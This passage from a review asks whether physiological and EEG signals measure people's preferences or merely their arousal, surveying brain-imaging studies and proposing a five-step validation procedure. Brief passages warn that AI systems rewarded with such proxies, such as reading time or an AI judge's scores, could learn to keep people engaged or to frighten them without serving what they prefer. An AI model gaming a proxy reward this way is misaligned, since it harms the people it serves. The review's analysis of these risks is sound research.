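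Mihić Zidar and colleagues tried to use this brain response in conversation with an AI system. They recorded two people watching the cursor and trained a separate program for each to tell whether a jump had gone the right way. The programs were right 67.4% and 64.1% of the time, above the 56.2% needed for statistical significance. The same two people then heard an AI agent complete sentences with expected or unexpected words. For example, someone eating soup could taste "salt" (expected) or "mold" (unexpected). The researchers illustrate the output of one program, which fluctuated constantly even on the original cursor recordings, so they did not test whether it detected agreement in speech. Even a successful test would not have shown what people prefer, because they can expect a word without liking what it says.

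### Feedback for language and image models

Other researchers have looked for signals that could replace the ratings used to train language and image models. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used EEG recordings of people reading sentences from film reviews. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recorded EEG while people looked at AI-generated images. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where people were looking as they read chatbot answers.

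| Study | People | Label | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Oseki | 12 | Whether the review was positive | 82.9% | 79.3% from the text alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Whether the viewer was satisfied | 80.7% | 50% by chance |
| Chang and colleagues | 59 | Which answer the reader preferred | 64% | 55% from the text alone |

Harada and Oseki's result has the highest accuracy but is the least directly related to preference. Readers had to judge the sentiment of each sentence, and a reader can recognise that a review is positive while hating the film. Adding EEG raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over a program that used only the words. When the researchers replaced the EEG with random noise, accuracy fell to 75.4%, so the gain did not come merely from giving the program more numbers.

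Some of that gain could still have come from arousal. The program had to choose between a positive sentence and either a negative or a neutral one. If emotional sentences are more arousing to read, a signal of arousal alone would help it tell positive sentences from neutral ones, but not from negative ones. Harada and Oseki then used the program's choices to train a small language model to write positive film reviews. The model performed about as well as one trained on human ratings, but the goal was again positive wording, not text that a particular reader would like.

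Zhang and colleagues asked viewers directly, two times, whether each image satisfied them, and discarded the trials where the answers differed. This made the labels more reliable but probably also removed many of the hard cases. A program that has to deal with undecided users would probably do worse than 80.7%.

They then used the program to decide when an image generator should try again. If the program classified the viewer's EEG as unsatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator produced a new image. For one generator, GPT-4o Image, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% at the end. A program of this accuracy could have produced much of the increase just by rejecting bad images. Suppose every new image has a 65% chance of satisfying the viewer and the program classifies 80% of them correctly. Of every 100 images, it accepts 52 good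 ones and 7 bad ones, so 88% of the accepted images are good.

But the rewriting could have improved the images by itself, since the language model could compare the image with the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. To find out what the EEG contributed, they would have needed a version that retried at random.

Chang and colleagues' crowdworkers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The most useful clues to their preferences included how long they spent on each answer and how far into it they read. These measures resemble viewing time, which was associated with arousal and interest rather than pleasantness in Lang and colleagues' experiment. People probably prefer what interests them more often when choosing an explanation of an unfamiliar topic than when looking at a car crash. If a system were rewarded for reading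 time when writing about alarming news, it might learn to write whatever kept people reading, whether or not they preferred it.

The 64% figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful clues using all the data, including the answers they later tested the program on. Accuracy was 61% when they included every clue, which avoids that problem.

The researchers also used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the models' answers out of 10 before and after this training. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 when the predictions came from text alone, 0.19 when they came from text, mouse and gaze data, and 0.35 when they came from text and mouse data. The predictions made without gaze data were slightly less accurate (62.7%) than those made with it. More accurate predictions can therefore be worse rewards, perhaps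 because the errors that gaze data introduced mattered more in training than in the test.

The AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was itself a proxy for human judgment. After the model was trained on the text-only predictions, the judge scored its answers 0.47 higher, whereas human annotators scored them 0.41 lower. After training on the predictions that used mouse and gaze data, both gave higher scores. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so their scores are uncertain too, but a developer who relied on the AI judge would have seen an improvement in both cases.

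None of the three studies reports a control for arousal. Zhang and colleagues used prompts of similar complexity so that difficulty would not explain the EEG differences, but a frustrating image and a delightful one could both be more arousing than an acceptable one. Before using any of these programs as a reward, a designer would need to test it on liked and disliked material that is equally arousing.

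### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes physiological data. Its preamble lists excitement, satisfaction and amusement among the emotions, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The preamble also describes serious concerns about the scientific basis for inferring emotions, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

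Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, it generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings extra obligations, including telling people that the system is in use. A film service that met those obligations could adapt to a viewer's pulse at home, but an employer could not use the same system to make its training videos more exciting.

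## What experiments would show that a signal tracks preference?

Neuroscientists who study how the brain represents value (how desirable something is to a person) face the same problem as designers who want to measure preference with a heart rate monitor. People pay more attention to things they value, prepare more strongly to act on them and become more aroused by them. A brain area that is more active when someone sees a favourite food could therefore be responding to the food's value or its salience. Researchers have designed experiments to separate the two, and similar experiments could test bodily signals.

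### Liked and disliked foods

Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, used fMRI to scan 20 people while they decided which foods they would eat. Half of the 60 foods were ones most people like, such as potato chips and candy bars, and half were ones most people dislike, such as liverwurst and baby food. Each food appeared four times, and participants had two seconds to answer "Strong No", "No", "Yes" or "Strong Yes" to eating it at the end of the experiment. The researchers then picked one trial at random and carried out the answer, so participants who said yes to a food might have to eat it.

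They gave each answer a value score and a salience score, which is the value score without its sign. The last column is the sum of the two scores, which is the pattern expected from a brain region that responds equally to value and salience.

| Answer | Value | Salience | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong No | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| No | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Activity in a region that represents value should rise steadily from "Strong No" to "Strong Yes". In a region that represents salience, it should fall and then rise. In a region that represents both equally, it should stay flat across the disliked foods and rise across the liked ones. With only liked foods, activity would rise in all three kinds of region, and the researchers could not have told them apart. *Appearance Matters*, a study of food packaging, found that the striatum was more active for packages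 that people chose, but it included no disliked products, so the activity could have reflected either value or salience.

Litt and colleagues found that activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, and in two parts of the cingulate cortex followed value but not salience. Activity in several other regions followed salience but not value, and did not differ significantly between "Strong Yes" and "Strong No". These regions included the posterior insula, which the researchers suggest is related to arousal. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both value and salience. It was also the best brain predictor of advertising success in the study by Venkatraman and colleagues, so some of that success may have come from salience.

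Litt and colleagues show that a signal can track value without tracking salience. However, they inferred salience from the strength of people's answers and did not report measuring bodily arousal. They also acknowledge that their salience score could not separate arousal from attention or preparation to move.

*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that used monkeys' behaviour to check their motivation. Cues signalled whether success at a task would bring one drop of juice or three, and whether failure would bring a one-second or eight-second time-out. The monkeys responded faster and made fewer errors when either the reward or the penalty was large. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fired more in both cases. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired most for the large reward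 and least for the large penalty.

### Strong and weak smells

In the food experiment, a food could be highly salient only if people felt strongly about it. With smells, researchers can more easily vary intensity and pleasantness separately by changing the concentration. Anderson, Christoff and colleagues used a pleasant and an unpleasant smell, each at two strengths, in *Dissociating neural representations of intensity and valence in human olfaction* (2003). According to *Functional MRI shows how brain lets you smell that smell* (2003), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the researchers scanned the brains of sixteen people as they smelled citral, which has a citrus scent, and valeric acid, which smells of sweat.

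A brain region that tracked intensity should respond more to the strong version of each smell, while one that tracked pleasantness should respond differently to citral and valeric acid, whatever their strength. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, fitted the intensity pattern. It responded more to strong valeric acid than to weak, although people found them equally unpleasant. Part of the right orbitofrontal cortex fitted the pleasantness pattern, responding equally to strong and weak citral and less to valeric acid.

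The researchers also included clean air, which participants judged far less intense than valeric acid. Some frontal areas still responded more to the air. These areas could therefore follow pleasantness even when the less pleasant stimulus was more intense.

Later studies complicated the result for the amygdala. *Integrated Neural Representations of Odor Intensity and Affective Valence in Human Amygdala* points out that comparing very pleasant smells with very unpleasant ones is enough only if responses change linearly from one to the other. In such a test, a region that responded to both extremes but not to neutral smells would appear to ignore pleasantness. A test of a bodily signal should therefore include neutral items. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports that neurons in the amygdala fired more for odours that people liked, so the amygdala does more than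 respond to intensity.

Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, used another test that would suit a bodily sensor. They analysed brain scans of three people who had each smelled 160 odours over 18 hours. They trained a program on only the unpleasant odours to predict pleasantness from brain activity, tested it on the pleasant ones, then did the reverse.

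Suppose a sensor reads 1 for a mildly disliked clip and 2 for a strongly disliked one. A program trained on those clips learns that higher readings mean less liking. If the sensor tracks arousal, it will also read 1 for a mildly liked clip and 2 for a strongly liked one, so the program will rank the liked clips in the wrong order. If a sensor tracks preference, its readings rise from strong dislike to strong liking, so a program trained on the disliked clips will rank the liked ones correctly. A ranking near chance suggests that the sensor responds to liked and disliked clips in unrelated ways.

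In the amygdala, the predictions were at chance. In the orbitofrontal cortex they were slightly reversed (a correlation of −0.07), which Sagar and colleagues take as a sign of salience. This result conflicts with the food experiment and with *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, which found similar orbitofrontal patterns for the values of good and bad outcomes. But the correlation comes from three people and accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance, so it is weak evidence against the earlier results.

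### A procedure for testing bodily signals

A designer could use these methods to test a bodily signal in five steps:

1. Measure preference with choices that have real consequences, and repeat the choices after arousal has subsided.
2. Compare liked and disliked items that are equally arousing.
3. Change arousal without changing preference, then change preference without changing arousal.
4. Test new people and new settings, including some where people like a different share of the items.
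5. Let a system optimise the signal, and check whether people prefer the results.

### Step 1: Choices with real consequences

Researchers need a measure of preference that does not share the sensor's errors. Leftover arousal can distort both people's ratings and the sensor's readings, so researchers could let people try each experience, wait until their heart rates return to resting levels, and then ask which experience in each pair they would rather repeat. If people know they will repeat the experience they chose in one randomly selected pair, they have a reason to take every choice seriously, and researchers don't have to carry out all of them.

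Researchers can use money to measure how strong a preference is. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, which gives people a reason to bid what an item is worth to them. A person makes a bid, and a random draw sets the price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys the item at that price. Someone who values a ride at €3 might have to pay €4 if they bid €5, or miss the chance to ride for €2 if they bid €1. Researchers could also ask people how much they would need to be paid to go through an experience they dislike.

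Scheffel, Zerna and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating individual subjective values of emotion regulation strategies*, used repeated offers instead. They taught 120 people three ways to control their reactions to unpleasant pictures: distraction, distancing and keeping a straight face. They then offered each person a choice between €2 for repeating a strategy they liked less and a smaller sum for repeating one they liked more, and adjusted the smaller sum until the two offers seemed equally good to that person. The resulting values predicted which strategy people later chose.

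The values were also related to activity in the corrugator, the frowning muscle, but this accounted for only about 0.1% of the variance, compared with about 13% for people's ratings of how useful each strategy was. This was a hard test for the corrugator, since keeping a straight face reduces frowning whether or not someone likes doing it. Still, the result shows that a signal that tracks valence well when people look at pictures may be nearly useless for predicting a different kind of choice.

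Repeating the choices on another day shows how consistent they are. Suppose people make the same choice both times in 80% of pairs. If they have a stable preference and make random errors with probability e on each occasion, the two choices agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

This gives an error rate of about 11%, so even a perfect signal would match only about 89% of single choices.

### Step 2: Equal arousal

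The test needs four kinds of items: liked and strongly arousing, liked and mildly arousing, disliked and strongly arousing, and disliked and mildly arousing. Researchers should choose the items separately for each person. One viewer could then like the same horror clip that another dislikes, which helps prevent a sensor from passing the test just because it responds to dark scenes or loud music.

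Suppose a viewer watches ten clips of each kind. All the disliked, highly arousing clips are frightening. Half of the liked, highly arousing clips are horror scenes, and the other half are football goals. None of the calm clips is frightening. Each of three sensors reads 8 when it detects what it tracks and 2 when it doesn't. The table shows the average readings.

| Type of clip | Arousal tracker | Fear detector | Preference tracker |
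|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, high arousal | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Liked, low arousal | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Disliked, high arousal | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Disliked, low arousal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Liked minus disliked | 0 | −1.5 | 6 |
| High arousal minus low arousal | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |

The arousal tracker has the same average for liked and disliked clips, and the preference tracker has the same average for arousing and calm clips. The fear detector reads 8 for every horror scene, whether or not the viewer enjoys it. Its average is lower for liked clips entirely because of the football, so a low reading doesn't indicate liking.

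To measure accuracy, researchers can pair each liked clip with a disliked one of equal arousal and use the sensor to guess which is liked, choosing at random when the readings are equal. The arousal tracker scores 50% and the preference tracker 100%. If lower readings are taken as a sign of liking, the fear detector scores 75% on arousing pairs and 50% on calm ones, or 62.5% overall. Its score on arousing pairs would rise to 100% without the enjoyed horror scenes and fall to 50% without the football. A test of any signal that might detect fear should therefore include fear that people enjoy.

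A signal that measures only arousal can seem to track preference if the researcher does not match the pairs for arousal. Suppose 80% of a viewer's liked clips are highly arousing, compared with 20% of the disliked ones. If the researcher pairs liked and disliked clips at random, the liked clip is more arousing in 64% of pairs, the disliked clip in 4%, and the two are equal in 32%. A researcher who predicts that the viewer likes the clip with the higher reading, and guesses when the readings are equal, will be right in all of the 64% and about half of the 32%, for a total of 80%. On pairs of equal arousal, the same method would still score only 50%, because the signal measures only arousal.

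Using pairs also removes the advantage of guessing the more common answer. Every pair contains one liked and one disliked clip, so guessing without information scores 50%.

Researchers should report results for each person as well as the average, because a signal that indicates liking in some people and disliking in others can score 50% overall. They also need enough pairs to tell a real signal from chance. With 100 independent pairs, a sensor with no information about preference will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. With 400 pairs, that range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

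Liked and disliked items are difficult to match on arousal. If researchers match them on skin conductance, they cannot then test whether skin conductance separates them, because the matching will have removed any difference. They could match the items on pupil size and felt arousal instead, but the items might still differ in other aspects of arousal. If disliked items remain more arousing by a fifth of a standard deviation, and arousal is normally distributed, a signal that tracks only arousal can score about 56% if lower readings are treated as a sign of liking.

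Some of the mismatch may come from how researchers select items. If they include a horror clip because a viewer gave it an unusually low arousal rating, part of that low rating was probably chance, and the clip is likely to be more arousing when the viewer sees it again. So researchers should measure arousal again during the test. They could also add pairs in which the liked item is slightly more arousing and pairs in which the disliked item is. If accuracy depends on which item is more arousing, the sensor is still partly tracking arousal.

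### Step 3: Changing arousal and preference separately

Matched items can differ in ways that nobody thought to match. A stronger test keeps the person and the item the same and changes one other thing. For example, researchers could ask people to cycle before watching some clips and rest before watching others, or give them coffee or decaffeinated coffee without saying which. If cycling raises the sensor's reading for a calm clip from 2 to 5 but people choose the clip just as often, the sensor is responding to something other than preference.

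Exercise and caffeine may also change preferences. Leftover arousal can make people like or dislike something more strongly, and a regular coffee drinker may enjoy everything less after decaffeinated coffee. Researchers should therefore repeat the choice test under each condition. If the choices change too, a change in the sensor's reading doesn't show that the sensor is wrong.

The opposite test changes preference while keeping arousal the same. Eating a lot of one food reduces its appeal more than that of other foods. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes an experiment that used this effect with the smells of banana and vanilla. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the change in the smell's reward value. In other studies, the primary olfactory cortex did not respond less to a smell after people had eaten their fill. A researcher could run a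 similar test with a heart rate monitor and two milkshakes, using the one people haven't drunk to control for the general effects of being full, such as sleepiness.

Even this comparison may not keep arousal constant. Bissonette and colleagues note that when neurons respond less after an animal has eaten its fill, the cause could be lower motivation rather than lower value. If a person's skin conductance falls after several milkshakes, the same two explanations are possible.

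Payments may provide a cleaner test. Cui and colleagues paid viewers according to a taxi's earnings so that they would all want it to do well. Researchers could instead show everyone the same race, with a randomly chosen half earning money if the red car wins and the rest if the blue car wins. Both groups would see the same events but want opposite outcomes. Winning money might be more or less arousing than missing out on it, so researchers would still need to measure arousal and perhaps adjust the sums.

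### Step 4: New people and settings

The relationship between a signal and liking can reverse from one setting to another. According to *Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food*, skin conductance was lower for better-liked products in studies of 128 people tasting beer and 81 people tasting fruit and vegetable juices. But it was higher for better-liked products in another study, which used sweet gums and odours with 120 people.

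Two studies from the same research group found conflicting links between heart rate and liking. *Dynamics of autonomic nervous system responses and facial expressions to odors* (He, Boesveldt and colleagues, 2014) found that an unpleasant fish smell raised heart rate in 26 young women. *ANS Responses and Facial Expressions Differentiate between the Taste of Commercial Breakfast Drinks* (de Wijk, He and colleagues, 2014) found that when 19 young adults sipped five breakfast drinks, heart rate was higher for the drinks they liked more. A program trained on the fish smell results to treat a faster heartbeat as a sign of dislike would tend to rank the drinks in the wrong order.

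To check for such reversals, researchers should finalize the program before collecting new data, then test it in one setting where people like most items and another where they dislike most of them. In the earlier example, the arousal tracker scored 80% on randomly paired clips because most liked clips were arousing and most disliked ones were calm. If instead 20% of liked clips and 80% of disliked ones were highly arousing, the same tracker would score 20%.

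Tiedemann, Alink and colleagues (2020), in *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat*, carried out part of this step with brain scans. They used 30 people's ratings to find patterns of amygdala activity that went with liking a food. In a separate scan, the patterns predicted what the same people were willing to eat. They also worked for a separate set of foods. The results do not show whether the patterns would work in other people, or after a meal, since participants had fasted overnight before both scans.

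Some signals may need calibration for each person. Researchers would then have to test the calibrated program on that person's later choices, preferably on another day. Calibration makes a sensor less convenient, because each user first has to make choices involving items they like and items they dislike. If the program needs 100 choices and stops working after a week, it may be easier to ask people what they want.

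### Step 5: Optimising the signal

A signal that passes the other tests could still fail when a system searches for the items with the highest readings, because some of those readings will overstate preference. The final test should therefore let a system learn from the signal and measure people's choices separately.

For example, a system could make three playlists for each viewer: one based on their own readings, one based on another viewer's readings, and one picked at random. Viewers would watch all three without knowing which was which. The next day, they would choose between pairs of playlists for another hour of viewing. If the playlist based on their own readings beat the random one, the signal might have helped. But if the playlist based on someone else's readings did equally well, the system had probably just found clips that most people like.

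Researchers should repeat the comparison as the system continues to learn, because people may stop preferring its playlists while the readings keep rising.

Such a system might learn to frighten or upset people, so participants need a way to stop it immediately. Researchers could also limit it at first to clips they have checked, which is safer but gives the system fewer chances to exploit the signal's errors. Passing the test with 200 approved clips would not show that the signal is safe to use with a program that makes its own clips.

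### Ethical limits and mistaken choices

Examples of experiences that are both disliked and highly arousing are the hardest to collect. Researchers should not terrify people who want to avoid fear, and people who volunteer for a frightening experiment are more likely than others to enjoy it. If participants can leave, the most distressed may do so before the sensor has recorded much, which would leave too few examples of unwanted arousal. Researchers can keep the recordings made before a participant leaves and treat the decision to leave as a choice.

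Researchers have used mild alternatives to strong unwanted fear in brain studies, including bad smells, unpleasant drinks and small losses of money. But a signal that distinguishes a liked smell from a disliked one may not distinguish enjoyable fear from terror. If researchers cannot ethically test strong unwanted fear, designers should not claim that the signal can detect it.

People's choices can also be mistaken. In earlier work that Scheffel and colleagues describe, people tended to repeat the strategy for controlling their emotions that took the least effort, even though they found another more effective. They may have been happy to trade effectiveness for ease, or they may have regretted it later. Asking them the next day whether they would make the same choice again would help distinguish these possibilities. A signal that predicted what people chose but not what they later endorsed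 might be tracking habit or craving, and a system that optimised it could strengthen both.

### What a failed step rules out

A signal that fails one step may still be useful for something more limited.

| What the signal fails to do | Use to rule out | Use that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices with real consequences | Measuring preference | Describing momentary feelings, if it matches people's ratings |
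| Separate liked from disliked items at equal arousal | Telling whether someone likes an item | Measuring the intensity of a reaction |
| Stay the same when only arousal changes | Measuring preference when people are active or have had caffeine | Comparisons at rest, if it works there |
| Change when only preference changes | Following changes in what someone wants | Measuring features of an item that stay the same, such as intensity |
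| Work with new people and settings | General use | Use with the same people in the same setting, with regular checks |
| Lead to better choices when a system optimises it | Use as a reward | Monitoring that does not affect what the system shows |

A signal that fails any of the steps usually should not be used as a reward either. An exception is when the situation already makes clear whether arousal is good or bad, as when a car is about to hit a wall. Even then, a designer would need to test what the system does when it optimises the signal.

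A bodily signal may help decide when to ask people what they prefer, even if it can't show the preference itself. Azari and colleagues analysed daily-life recordings in which changes in the time between heartbeats triggered requests for people to report how they felt. Similarly, when a viewer's heart rate changes sharply, a film service could ask whether they want to continue, and act on the answer rather than the heart rate. It should also ask at random times, because the heart rate of someone who is bored or quietly unhappy might never change enough to trigger a question.

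A signal can also serve as a limit instead of a target. For example, before a virtual roller coaster ride, a rider could set a heart rate above which the ride would slow down. The monitor would not need to detect whether the rider was enjoying it, because the rider would have already decided how much arousal to accept.
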